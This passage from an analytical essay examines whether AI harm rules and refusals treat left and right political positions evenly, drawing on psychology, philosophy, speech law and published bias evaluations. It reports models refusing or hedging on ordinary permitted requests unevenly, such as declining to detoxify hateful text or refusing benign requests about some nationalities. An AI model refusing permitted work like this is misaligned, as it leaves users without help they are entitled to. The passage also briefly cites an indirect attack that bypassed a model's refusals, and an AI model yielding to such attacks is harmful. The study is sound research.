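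McGrath and Haslam (2020), in *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale*, measured how much individuals differ in how broadly they define harm. They wrote 40 short scenes that might or might not be examples of bullying, mental disorder, prejudice or trauma, and asked people to rate from 1 to 6 how much they agreed that each scene was an example. In one scene, a woman in a mall sees two African American men and clutches her purse without realising it. In another, a fifteen-year-old finds it hard to make friends after his family moves. Among 301 Americans, more liberal people tended to give higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.40. With several other traits held constant, the difference between an extremely conservative person and an extremely liberal one was about half a point.

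The difference is real but not huge. A correlation of 0.40 means that politics accounts for about 16 percent of the variation. Among 339 psychology undergraduates, mostly Asian or Anglo-Australian, the correlation was only 0.16, and politics no longer predicted the ratings once McGrath and Haslam controlled for other traits. Neither group represents a whole population, and none of the scenes asked whether a government policy was harmful. Still, the results suggest that liberals and conservatives share much of their concept of harm and differ mainly in how far it extends. A company with mostly liberal annotators would probably end up with a somewhat broader harm rule than one with a balanced group.

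### Who counts as vulnerable

People can agree about what harm is and still disagree about who suffers it. The psychologists Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray argue that people judge an act immoral when they see someone intentionally damaging a vulnerable victim. Their theory, called dyadic morality because it involves two parties, treats harm as something people perceive to different degrees. People who already think an act is wrong also tend to see a victim in it. If Schein and Gray are right, asking annotators which of two replies is more harmful won't reliably separate harm from disapproval. Someone who finds the visa cut repugnant may sincerely report that the statement hurts people.

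Womick and colleagues examined how liberals and conservatives differ in their beliefs about victims, using 12 studies with more than 6,000 participants. The studies included surveys, experiments, a reaction-time test and real donations to charity. Liberals saw immigrants, racial minorities and the environment as much more vulnerable than powerful people such as CEOs or religious objects such as the Bible (Manne, 2026, *Management study finds political battles stem from opposing views*). Conservatives saw all of these as about equally vulnerable. Both groups largely agreed that it is wrong to hurt whatever is vulnerable.

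This finding complicates the idea that developers have simply left out conservative values such as loyalty and sanctity. Womick and colleagues found that beliefs about vulnerability usually explained the link between ideology and moral judgement better than values separate from harm did. If so, a conservative who objects to a harm rule may care about harm as much as the developer does but think the rule protects too few people.

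A rule that gives extra protection to a list of vulnerable groups fits the liberal picture, in which vulnerability belongs to groups. A rule that protects every individual from the same conduct fits the conservative picture, in which vulnerability is more evenly spread. Under the first rule, an insult to immigrants is worse than the same insult to people who oppose immigration, whereas under the second the two are equally bad. A developer has to choose one of these rules or a mixture of them, and no choice will look neutral to everybody.

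Part of the disagreement is factual, though. Womick and colleagues measured people's beliefs about how vulnerable a group is, but crime or health records could show that some groups actually suffer more. If immigrants are attacked far more often than opponents of immigration, a developer has a reason to worry more about incitement against immigrants. Such records can't be used to determine how much more protection a higher risk justifies, or whether that protection should extend from threats to insults, or even to unwelcome policies.

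Lists of protected groups often omit political opinion. Peters (2022), in *Algorithmic Political Bias in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, gives a reason to worry about this omission. Peters says an AI system shows algorithmic political bias when it tends to violate a moral or social standard in a way that unfairly benefits or disadvantages people, groups or content because of their political orientation. The main examples are hiring and scholarships. In one experiment Peters cites, Democrats and Republicans chose between two students for a scholarship, and most chose the one who shared their politics even when the other had higher grades.

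Democratic societies have strong norms against racial and gender bias but much weaker ones against political bias. Peters argues that the hostility people tolerate in an election campaign can spill over into decisions where politics should be irrelevant, including the labelling of training data. An annotator has probably heard many warnings against marking down a black applicant's CV but may never have thought about marking down a conservative's or a socialist's. Such bias could affect judgements of harm without any bad intention, though Peters's evidence is about people's decisions in other fields, not about annotators at AI companies.

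Peters also recognises why the norms differ. People partly choose their politics, some political views support harming others, and open hostility between opponents can be healthy in a democracy. German law protects political belief, but the law in Britain and many US states generally does not. The "red line" between views that people may fairly reject and views they should tolerate can depend on value judgements that change over time. Similar problems make it hard to isolate the cases in which a filter is biased if a company deliberately designed it to carry out a policy, such as removing Nazi content, so Peters sets such filters aside. Sanitization under a harm rule is largely this kind of filtering. Peters therefore explains how political bias could enter a harm rule, but does not provide a test for detecting it.

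### How sure a developer has to be

Nobody can be certain what a text will lead to, so a developer also has to decide how likely harm must be before the model suppresses something. This is an instance of what philosophers of science call inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that evidence never fully proves a scientific hypothesis, so scientists have to judge how much evidence is enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should demand much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

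Heather Douglas extended the argument in 2000, using studies of whether dioxins cause cancer in rats. Pathologists examining the same slides of rat liver disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Counting the borderline slides as tumours risked overstating the danger and causing needless regulation, while not counting them risked leaving people exposed. So the consequences of error matter even when scientists are only describing their data. An annotator labelling a borderline text as harmful or harmless is in much the same position.

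A formula makes the trade-off explicit. Let *p* be the probability that a text is harmful, *H* the cost of missing a harmful text, and *S* the cost of suppressing a harmless one. Keeping the text has an expected cost of *pH*, and suppressing it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*S*. Suppression is the cheaper choice when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*S*, which is the same as

*p* > *S*/(*S* + *H*).

Suppose a cautious developer thinks that missing a harmful text is nine times as bad as suppressing a harmless one, so *S* = 1 and *H* = 9. The threshold is then 0.1, and the model should suppress a text with a 0.3 probability of being harmful, because keeping it has an expected loss of 2.7 and suppressing it only 0.7. A second developer, who thinks both mistakes are equally bad (*S* = *H* = 1), has a threshold of 0.5 and keeps the same text, at an expected loss of 0.3 instead of 0.7.

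The two developers agree about the text and the evidence. They disagree about how bad it is to silence someone compared with letting an injury happen, and further study of the text won't settle that.

The choice of threshold can create a political gap even when developers don't consider a statement's politics. In a hypothetical case, 20 percent of restrictionist statements and 5 percent of expansionist ones have a probability of harm between 0.1 and 0.5, and all the others are below 0.1. The cautious developer would suppress every statement in that range, while the second developer would suppress no statements at all.

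A developer might also use different values of *H* for the two sides. If a company fears being called racist more than being called hostile to conservatives, it might act as though *H* were 9 for a restrictionist text and 1 for an expansionist one. If both texts scored 0.3, the model would suppress only the restrictionist one. The company could defend this by showing that hostility to immigrants leads to worse injuries than hostility to their opponents does. But if *H* measures bad publicity, the company is protecting itself and can't defend the difference as harm avoidance.

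Widening the definition of harm changes both sides of the formula. The visa cut might have a 0.05 chance of counting as harmful under a narrow definition and a 0.3 chance under a wide one. If the cautious developer keeps *H* at 9, the threshold stays at 0.1 and the wide definition leads to the statement being suppressed. But a wide definition includes milder injuries, so missing one should do less damage on average, and *H* should fall. If *H* falls to 2, the threshold rises to one third and the statement stays. A developer who adopts the wide definition but keeps the penalty that suited the narrow one will suppress too much, even by its own values.

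Richard Jeffrey objected to Rudner in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject anything, because they can report a probability and let others decide what to do. A chatbot could do something similar by writing the text and attaching a warning. Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's objection and pointed out that reporting a probability means accepting the hypothesis that the probability has that value. There is also a practical difficulty, because a model that answers as the restrictionist has to write either the visa cut or something else, so somebody must have set a threshold, even if only by choosing the training data.

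### Three kinds of neutrality

Political philosophers have long argued about whether a state can be neutral between its citizens' religions and ways of life, and they have distinguished several meanings of "neutral". John Rawls separated neutrality of aim from neutrality of effect. A state is neutral in aim if it does nothing "intended to favor or promote" one comprehensive doctrine over another (quoted in Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025, *Political Neutrality in AI is Impossible*). It is neutral in effect if its actions give no doctrine more followers or influence. Rawls thought neutrality of effect was impossible, since even fair institutions will suit some ways of life better than others.

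In 1989, Will Kymlicka similarly distinguished neutrality in a policy's consequences from neutrality in its justification. A state justifies a law neutrally if its reasons don't assume that one way of life is better than another. Alan Patten later proposed neutrality of treatment, under which a state is neutral if it helps and hinders rival ways of life to the same extent, whatever its motives and even if one of them then attracts more people.

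These ideas don't apply perfectly to language models. A government has to decide how many visas to issue, so it can't be neutral about immigration policy, but a language model doesn't issue visas and can state the case for any number. The table applies the three kinds of neutrality to four possible rules for a model.

| Rule | Neutral in aim? | Neutral in effect? | Neutral in treatment? |
|---|---|---|---|
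| No dehumanising insults about anyone | Yes | Only if both sides use them equally | Yes |
| No dehumanising insults about immigrants | Perhaps, if the aim is to prevent attacks | Probably not | No |
| No arguments for keeping people out | Not if the reason is that borders are unjust | No | No |
| Suppress the same share of each side's statements | Yes, if the aim is balance | Yes | Not if one side is more abusive |

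Neutrality of effect can lead a model to suppress inoffensive statements, which few people on either side would call an improvement. In the earlier hypothetical case, a rule against hostile wording removes 27 percent of restrictionist statements and 9 percent of expansionist ones. To raise the second figure to 27 percent, the model would also have to suppress about a fifth of the inoffensive expansionist statements.

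Neutrality of aim is easier to defend but hard to check from outside. It is also a weak requirement, because a developer who wanted only to protect would-be migrants from distress, and not to help the left, could still silence restrictionists by banning arguments for visa cuts.

Neutrality of treatment is the most useful of the three for an audit because outsiders can test it with matched pairs. But someone has to decide which statements match, and anyone who thinks a visa cut would cause far more suffering than open entry will reject pairing the two. Researchers who rate severity in experiments face the same objection.

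Fisher and colleagues conclude that a model can't be truly neutral. They argue that there is no neutral point between left and right, because a moderate view is also a political position. Even silence tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. If a model refuses to discuss visas, for instance, it arguably helps people who want the number of visas to stay the same. Their other reasons are practical, such as bias in training data and randomness in a model's answers.

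They don't think developers should give up, however. They take from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and they propose eight ways of approximating it. For a single answer, a model can:

- refuse;
- give related facts without answering;
- present all reasonable viewpoints;
- take a side and label the answer as biased.

A developer can also make a whole system give everyone the same answers, make it reflect each user's own politics, or publish its known biases. The last approximation is to have many models with different biases and let people choose among them.

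Each approximation has drawbacks. Refusal is clear and safe but unhelpful, and Fisher and colleagues warn that refusing only one side's requests makes the system as a whole biased. Presenting all reasonable viewpoints is more informative, but somebody has to decide which viewpoints are reasonable. The restrictionist's visa cut would surely qualify, and a claim that immigrants are an inferior race would not, but the people deciding might disagree about a wish to end all immigration permanently.

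An experiment by Fisher and colleagues shows how value judgements enter a measure of neutrality. They chose the desired kind of response for each type of question, and they call these choices subjective. They wanted several viewpoints on political opinions but a direct answer on universal rights, which they took from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several viewpoints on 68.8 percent of the questions about rights, which counted as excessive caution. Of the models tested, all now old, GPT-4o came closest to the desired responses overall, but it also classified the responses, and a human check of small samples found only 75 percent agreement.

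Treating human rights as settled is a value judgement, but a much less partisan one than treating a particular number of visas as settled. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes a right to seek asylum but no general right to immigrate. A model that followed it would directly answer a question about the right to seek asylum, but give both sides on how many visas to issue.

### Speech law as a test

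American courts have spent decades deciding when a rule against harmful speech favours a viewpoint, and their reasoning gives a more precise test than the word "neutral" does. The First Amendment binds governments, so a company that fails the test isn't breaking the law. Fisher and colleagues point out that companies also have speech rights. The cases are useful here only for recognising a one-sided rule.

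*R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992) concerned a teenager accused of burning a cross in a black family's yard. A city ordinance made it a crime to display a symbol knowing it would arouse anger, alarm or resentment on the basis of race, colour, creed, religion or gender. The state's highest court had interpreted the ordinance to cover only "fighting words", personal insults likely to provoke immediate violence, which a government may ban altogether. The US Supreme Court still struck it down. Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, reasoned that the city had banned fighting words for only one side of a debate. The ordinance let someone carry a sign abusing all anti-Catholic bigots but barred an opponent from carrying one that abused all Catholics in the same terms.

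Rules that protect national origin but not political opinion have the same structure, since they ban the insult "parasites" but may allow "inbred trash". By Scalia's reasoning, a government would have to ban both insults or neither.

John Paul Stevens agreed that the ordinance was invalid, but for a different reason. He thought it was even-handed, though, because it barred both sides from attacking a person's race or religion and let both attack a person's ideas. Under such a rule, an expansionist in the immigration debate may not insult a restrictionist's national origin either. But he has little wish to, because what he dislikes is the restrictionist's opinion. Stevens describes the rule's wording better than Scalia does, but Scalia is right about how it would work in an argument about immigration.

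*Matal v. Tam* (2017) tested a broader rule. Simon Tam wanted to register his band's name, the Slants, as a trademark. The members were Asian American and meant to reclaim the slur, but the trademark office refused under a law against registering names that disparage people. The government argued that the law was neutral because it protected every group from disparagement. All eight justices who took part found the law unconstitutional. Anthony Kennedy, writing for four of them, explained that a rule can forbid disparagement by all sides and still favour a viewpoint, because it allows approval and punishes disapproval.

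This reasoning extends beyond the table. A rule against insulting anyone applies equally to both personas, yet a broad version of it would allow "Immigrants have made this city better" and forbid "Immigrants have made this city worse". The restrictionist's case depends more on negative statements about immigrants, so he would lose more of it. On other subjects, such as billionaires or the police, the same rule would probably restrict the left more. Most users may well want a civil chatbot, but civility is a preference about content, and it restricts arguments that criticise people more than arguments that praise them.

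The most recent case concerns a rule based on a specific claim of harm. Colorado banned licensed counsellors from practising "conversion therapy" on minors, meaning attempts to change their sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a Christian counsellor who uses only talk therapy, challenged the law. On March 31, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled for her, eight to one, in *Chiles v. Salazar* (Bloomberg Government, *Liberal Bloc Splits in Supreme Court’s Conversion Therapy Ruling*, 2026).

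Neil Gorsuch's majority opinion in Chiles v. Salazar held that the law discriminated by viewpoint because it let a counsellor affirm a client's identity but not try to change it, according to Syracuse Law Review's *The First Amendment in Therapy*. Middle Tennessee State University's *Chiles v. Salazar (2026)* says the Court found the ban unconstitutional. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) says more narrowly that the law now faces strict scrutiny. That test requires the state to prove that its restriction is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. Boso's *Chiles v. Salazar* notes that the ruling also covers only the law's application to Chiles's own talk therapy.

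Critics think the Court mistook a safety rule for a political one. Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Chiles v. Salazar* argues that a counsellor's words are part of the care she provides, and that states should be able to protect children from harmful treatment. Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter, warned that the ruling could undermine the states' power to regulate medical care. If the evidence shows that counselling hurts children only when it pushes in one direction, a rule based on harm will restrict only that direction. The same could be true of some political statements, so a harm rule that favours a viewpoint may still be justified.

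Elena Kagan and Sonia Sotomayor joined the majority but said that a more neutral law would be a harder case. They distinguished restricting a viewpoint from restricting a subject and accused Jackson of "collapsing" the two, as quoted in Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court, minus Jackson, upholds Constitution in Colorado ‘conversion therapy’ case*, an opinion piece that supports the ruling. The distinction is useful for classifying a model's behaviour. A model that won't argue for any position on the number of visas is restricting a subject, while one that argues for more visas but not for fewer is restricting a viewpoint, even if the developer sincerely believes that only the argument for fewer does harm.

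### Whether every definition is equally arbitrary

Developers and their critics both need some definitions of harm to be fairer than others, even if every definition contains value judgements. If all definitions were equally arbitrary, a developer could pick whichever it liked but could not defend its choice as fairer than the alternatives, and a restrictionist would have no grounds for calling that choice unfair.

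The conclusion doesn't follow anyway. Doctors make a value judgement when they decide what counts as high blood pressure, because they have to weigh preventing strokes against the side effects of treating healthy people. A threshold that put the whole population on medication would still be bad. Reasonable people can disagree about which threshold within a range is best and still reject any threshold outside it.

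Douglas argues that values may properly influence how much evidence a scientist demands, but may not replace evidence. A developer who sets *H* high because harassment ruins people's lives is using values in the first way. If annotators raise the estimated probability of harm from 0.05 to 0.3 because they dislike restrictionists, they are substituting values for evidence, and their estimate is wrong. Developers and critics can both object to that error without agreeing on how bad harassment is.

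Some statements also require more contested judgements than others to classify as harmful. A developer who suppresses "They're parasites" need only assume that dehumanising people can hurt them, which both sides mostly accept. A developer who suppresses "Cut visas by three quarters" as harmful has to assume that the people it would shut out have a right to come, or at least that their losses count for more than the possible benefits to workers. The developer also has to assume that stating the policy makes those losses more likely, and that preventing them matters more than letting people hear the argument. Any of these assumptions might be correct, but most restrictionists would reject at least one.

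A developer could respond by suppressing only what people across the political spectrum recognise as harmful. This would reduce the unevenness that comes from disputed judgements, and McGrath and Haslam's findings suggest that the rule would still cover a lot. It would still involve a value judgement, because it would give less protection to people whose injuries are real but not yet widely recognised, such as adults who were mistreated at work when people used the word "bullying" only about children.

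## Do equally harmful positions from left and right get equal treatment?

If harm avoidance explains the unevenness, a model should suppress equally harmful positions from left and right equally often, whereas bias should leave a gap between them. Overall suppression rates can't distinguish these explanations, because they depend on both how harmful each side's statements are and how the model treats them. Researchers have to either adjust for harmfulness afterwards or compare equally harmful positions from the start.

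### Splitting a gap into content and treatment

In this invented case, severe texts are three times as common on the right as on the left. The model suppresses severe texts at the same rate on both sides, but it suppresses mild right-coded texts twice as often as mild left-coded ones.

| | Right-coded | Left-coded |
|---|---|---|
| Severe texts | 30 | 10 |
| Severe texts suppressed | 24 (80%) | 8 (80%) |
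| Mild texts | 70 | 90 |
| Mild texts suppressed | 14 (20%) | 9 (10%) |
| Total suppressed, out of 100 | 38 | 17 |

The gap is 21 points. To split it, let *h* be the share of a side's texts that are severe, *s* the rate at which the model suppresses severe texts, and *m* the rate for mild ones. The number 1 marks the right and 2 the left, and a bar marks the average of the two sides. Then

gap = (*h*₁ − *h*₂)(*s̄* − *m̄*) + *h̄*(*s*₁ − *s*₂) + (1 − *h̄*)(*m*₁ − *m*₂).

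The first term is the part due to content, 0.2 × (0.80 − 0.15), or 13 points. The other two terms are the part due to unequal treatment. Severe texts add nothing to this second part, because both rates are 80 percent, and mild texts add 0.8 × 0.10, or 8 points. So both accounts would be partly right about this model.

Averages are a compromise. With the left's suppression rates as the standard, content would account for 14 points and treatment for 7, while the right's rates would give 12 and 9. (The earlier example that divided a 25-point gap into 18 and 7 used the expansionist's rates. Averages would make it 17 and 8.)

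The calculation takes the label "severe" as given, so it can't reveal a slant in the label. Suppose 10 of the 30 severe right-coded texts are blunt calls for visa cuts, and the model suppressed 8 of them. If a second researcher classes all 10 as mild, the right has 80 mild texts, of which the model suppressed 22, or 27.5 percent. The 21-point gap then splits into 6 points for content and 15 for treatment. If the second researcher moved another 10 texts in the same way, treatment would account for the whole gap, although neither the texts nor the model had changed. Any split therefore depends on how severity is defined, and it makes sense to repeat the calculation with labels from coders on both the left and the right.

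### The outcome test

Another approach is to measure what share of the texts the model suppressed was truly harmful. Economists use this method, called an outcome test, to look for discrimination in police searches. If searches of one group turn up contraband less often, the police may be searching that group on weaker evidence. Similarly, if a smaller share of the suppressed texts was truly harmful among right-coded texts than among left-coded ones, the model probably suppresses right-coded texts on weaker evidence of harm.

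The test gives the wrong answer in the invented case above. If the severe texts are the truly harmful ones, 24 of the 38 suppressed right-coded texts were harmful (63 percent), but only 8 of the 17 suppressed left-coded texts were (47 percent). The model was twice as likely to suppress a harmless text from the right, yet by this test it appears too quick to suppress texts from the left. The percentage for the right is higher only because there were more harmful right-coded texts to begin with.

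The outcome test can also indicate unequal treatment where there is none. Suppose a filter suppresses every text with at least a 50 percent chance of being harmful. On the right, it suppresses 30 texts with a 90 percent chance and 10 with a 60 percent chance, so about 33 of the 40 are harmful. On the left, it suppresses 10 texts with a 90 percent chance and 10 with a 60 percent chance, so about 15 of the 20 are harmful. The harmful share of suppressed texts is 82.5 percent on the right and 75 percent on the left, even though the filter used the same threshold for both.

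A fairer comparison would look only at borderline texts, which the filter barely suppressed. Researchers can pick these out if the filter produces scores. A chatbot usually refuses without giving a score, and since it never wrote the text, the researcher has to judge the request instead. Somebody also has to decide what was harmful, so the dispute over definitions comes back.

### Matched pairs

Matched pairs control for content by giving every right-coded request a left-coded partner of equal severity. This makes *h*₁ equal to *h*₂, so the first term of the formula disappears and any remaining gap is unequal treatment. Only pairs in which the model refuses one request and answers the other indicate the direction of that gap. If a model refuses only the right-coded request in 8 of 100 pairs and only the left-coded one in 3, the gap is 5 percentage points.

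A model's total refusal rate is a poor guide to how often it refuses just one half of a pair. *Poli-Bias* (2026) measured both on paired prompts about international conflicts:

| Model | Responses refused outright | Pairs with only one refusal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.1% | 3.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 20.3% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 22.2% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 10.6% | 12.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.7% | 0.0% |

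The first three models refuse about a fifth of the time, but Qwen3.5-122B is nearly five times as likely as GPT-OSS-120B to refuse only one half of a pair. The larger Qwen model refuses half as often as GPT-OSS-120B but is still three times as likely to refuse only one half. These pairs compare countries, not left and right. The Qwen models also often reject the premise of one version and accept the other's, which suggests that they find some of the scenarios less believable. *Poli-Bias* notes that this needs a different remedy than a preference for one country would. One-sided refusals are therefore good evidence of unequal treatment but weaker evidence of its cause.

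Phan and colleagues pair subjects that play similar roles in political debate, such as socialism with capitalism and Obama with Reagan, and ask the model to praise and criticise each. This matching is open to dispute because a similar role in debate doesn't guarantee similar harm. That is a small worry for Obama and Reagan but a larger one for Islam and Christianity.

### Anthropic's test

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. One pair concerns Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. The tasks include persuasive essays, stories, jokes and evaluations of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses on whether the model gave both sides similar depth and evidence, whether it acknowledged opposing views, and whether it refused.

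| Model | Even-handed pairs | Responses acknowledging opposing views | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | near 0% |
| Llama 4 | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent for even-handedness and GPT-5 89 percent.

These refusal rates combine the two sides, so they don't show which side was refused more often, but they do limit how large the difference could be. If all of Sonnet 4.5's refusals fell on one side, that side's rate would be 6 percent and the other's zero. By the same arithmetic, the gap could be at most 18 points for Llama 4 and 10 points for Opus 4.1. The limit for Opus 4.1 should be about 5 points, because a pair with only one refusal should fail the even-handedness grade, and only 5 percent of its pairs failed. On these requests, outright refusal can't have produced a gap of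 more than about 6 points in either Claude model.

A model could also hedge more on one side than the other. Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged opposing views in 35 percent of its responses, which could mean 35 percent on each side, or 50 percent on one and 20 percent on the other. If it usually added a "however" to a case for visa cuts but not to a case for open borders, the refusal rate wouldn't reflect the difference. The even-handedness grade might reflect some of it, since the grader compares the strength of the two responses.

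The requests mostly come from ordinary American political disputes, so they test how models treat mild positions. They offer little evidence about severely harmful ones, where the harm-avoidance explanation is strongest.

Anthropic also tested Claude with the instructions that its chatbot receives before each conversation, which tell it to be even-handed. It ran Grok 4 and Llama 4 with their own instructions, but GPT-5 and Gemini without any. Anthropic says such instructions can appreciably change the results. Developers who build on Claude don't have to use the chatbot's instructions, so the model that writes a synthetic dataset may be less even-handed than the one Anthropic tested.

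Having Claude grade Claude is an obvious weakness, so Anthropic checked its grades against another model's. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 about even-handedness 92 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent agreement in a similar exercise with human graders. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, which covers a sample of 250 prompts, the two graders differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one response said only that the issue was complex and that people disagree about it, while Claude failed them. For anyone worried about sanitization, Claude's grade is the right one, because such a response withholds the position that the user asked for.

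Anthropic also converts the grader's probabilities into a pass or fail at 0.5, which can hide slight bias. A pair rated 55 percent likely to be even-handed counts the same as one rated 99 percent, so a model could favour one side slightly in hundreds of pairs and still pass most of them.

Scores were much lower under a stricter grading scheme. Phan and colleagues had GPT-5.5 look for 38 rhetorical techniques, such as adding caveats to only one side, and no existing model scored above 47.4 percent. The models and requests differ from Anthropic's, but much of the gap between that figure and Anthropic's 94 to 97 percent must come from how each grading scheme defines bias.

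Phan and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, on about 500 prompts for each of their two measures. Its score for even-handed rhetoric rose from 20.9 to 61.5 percent, and its score for helpfulness on political requests from 51.6 to 95.1 percent. They found that rewarding balance alone pushed the model towards hedging and refusing on both sides, so they also rewarded helpfulness. If so little training can remove so much of the difference, it is harder to believe the difference was necessary. A defender could still argue that the retrained model does more harm, which neither score measures.

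Anthropic reports in its documentation for Claude Opus 4.8 that the model is substantially more likely than Opus 4.7 to acknowledge opposing perspectives in political discussions. This could be an improvement, but if the extra caveats went mainly to one side's arguments, Opus 4.8 would treat the two sides less equally than Opus 4.7 did.

### OpenAI's test

OpenAI wrote about 500 questions for its October 2025 test, with five versions on each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. In the questions about the border, the charged liberal version includes the phrase "racist border militarization" and the charged conservative one describes the country as "being invaded". GPT-5 thinking graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing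 without a valid reason.

OpenAI gives worst-case bias scores of 0.138 for its older model o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 1 is very biased. The GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than their predecessors. Refusals were rare, and OpenAI gives no separate refusal rates for liberal and conservative questions. It does report that strongly charged liberal questions pulled the models away from objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. The models may have been more willing to join in with an angry liberal than with an angry conservative, but this is a guess, because the score measures how far an answer departs from objectivity and not in which direction.

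OpenAI counts a refusal as biased only if it has no valid justification under the Model Spec. So if a rule in the Model Spec restricts one political side more than the other, the refusals it produces still count as unbiased. The formula has the same blind spot with "severe".

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias. Most people ask ChatGPT about things other than politics, so the share among political responses could be much higher. If one response in 1,000 were about politics (an invented figure), 0.01 percent of all responses would be 10 percent of the political ones.

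Anthropic and OpenAI each chose the topics, defined the faults and picked the grader for their own tests, and both train their models towards the standard they test. A model can improve on familiar kinds of question without becoming fairer elsewhere. Anthropic reduced this problem by releasing its prompts and grading instructions, and Phan and colleagues have already reused the prompts. OpenAI published example questions and a simplified version of its instructions, so outsiders can judge its approach but not repeat the test exactly.

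### Why bias scores can miss refusals

Anthropic and OpenAI count refusals, but many bias tests discard them before scoring because a two-line apology contains nothing to score. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) examined these refusals in *Refusal Is Not Scored*. They asked three small models about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions, in situations such as renting a room or working together. Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 requests about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. In a second set of requests, about what action to take in such situations, it refused 58 of 60 about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans. The other two models never refused.

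Kashif and colleagues then put the refusals back and ran seven automatic measures of bias on all the responses. None identified the difference in refusals. Refusals counted as clean under one word list, so including them lowered the measured disparity between North Koreans and Americans from 2.16 to 1.95. The results from another list appeared to show the problem, but only because the list contained "can" and the software had split "can't" in two.

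The same thing could easily happen with political positions. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 right-coded requests and gives slanted answers to 12 of the other 60. It refuses 10 of 100 left-coded requests and gives slanted answers to 9 of the other 90. Then 20 percent of its answers to right-coded requests are slanted, compared with 10 percent for left-coded requests. If the scorer counts refusals as unbiased answers, the figures fall to 12 and 9 percent, and the model looks almost fair.

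A better scorer wouldn't fix this, because it evaluates one response at a time, and a polite refusal looks harmless until it is compared with what the other group received. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate alongside the bias in completed answers, with a third category for answers that begin with a disclaimer. Disclaimers and refusals may affect different groups. In their first set of requests, 28 of the 160 scored answers about Americans began by saying the writer was an AI, compared with 8 of 137 about North Koreans.

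Small technical choices can also change the measured gap in refusals. Twenty of Llama's refusals in the second set used a curly apostrophe in "can't", and a search for the straight one missed them all. That error alone would have cut the ratio of refusal rates from 1.76 to 1.15. The gap comes from one small model and is unrelated to left and right, but a political audit that searches for stock phrases could make the same mistake.

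### Severe texts and their targets

Evidence about severe texts comes mostly from hate speech studies, which compare the groups attacked rather than the speakers' politics. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, gave nine models hateful texts and asked them to remove the abuse while keeping the meaning. Refusing this request protects nobody, since the user is trying to make the text less hateful. The models still refused or added unnecessary moral advice in roughly 3 to 32 percent of cases, depending on the model and the dataset.

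Texts about some subjects were refused more often than others. Nationality's share of the refusals was 1.63 times its share of all the texts. The ratio was 1.49 for religion, 1.36 for political ideologies and 0.81 for gender and sex. Some of this difference may be unequal treatment, but the refused texts were also generally more toxic than average, and Im and colleagues don't adjust the ratios for that.

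A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 20 percent of all texts are severe but 40 percent of those about nationality are, and the model refuses 30 percent of severe texts and 5 percent of mild ones, whatever the subject. It would then refuse 10 percent of all texts and 15 percent of those about nationality. That ratio of 1.5 is close to the real one, even though the model treats all subjects alike. To find out which explanation is right, researchers would need the ratios at each level of toxicity. They would also have to divide "political ideologies", which the study treats as one category, into left and right.

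One result suggests that harm doesn't fully explain the refusals. When Im and colleagues translated the English texts into Chinese, had the model clean them up and translated them back, refusals fell from 11.78 to 1.09 percent, although they report that the content remained comparable. Translating a text into Chinese doesn't make it less hateful, so the models seem to have been reacting partly to familiar English wording.

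In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2026) studied requests for harmful content about particular groups, which a model should refuse. Refusals varied with the target's gender, sexual orientation, nationality and religion, so some groups got less protection than others. They then tried an indirect attack against the groups that the models had protected, and it succeeded against Llama 3.1 in about 89 percent of trials. In this case, even the protected groups got very little of the safety that people sometimes use to justify uneven refusals.

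Equal treatment would mean more refusals in this case and fewer in the detoxification study. Making a model more permissive overall could help the restrictionist with his visa cut, but it could also let through more abuse of groups the model already protects poorly.

### Equal treatment of users

A model can also respond differently to the same request depending on who makes it. The clearest early evidence is *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, which found that the model refused both left-leaning and right-leaning requests more often when they conflicted with the user's politics.

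The study's refusal rates don't describe political requests in general, because the researchers kept only requests that ChatGPT refused for some of the 22 test personas but not all. They also didn't match the two sides' requests for severity. For example, one side's requests include how to dismantle public healthcare, and the other's include a case for nationalising all major industries. The six-point gap between conservative-leaning and liberal-leaning requests is therefore weak evidence of bias against conservatives. The 30-point effect of the user's politics is more convincing because the requests stayed the same.

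Timoneda also kept the question fixed and varied the user, but in longer and more natural conversations. Each scripted user revealed a political identity through small talk, asked a question, and pressed twice for a direct answer. Two AI judges scored separately whether the system took a position and what it was. Timoneda counts an answer without a position as a refusal, so these refusal rates are not comparable with Anthropic's.

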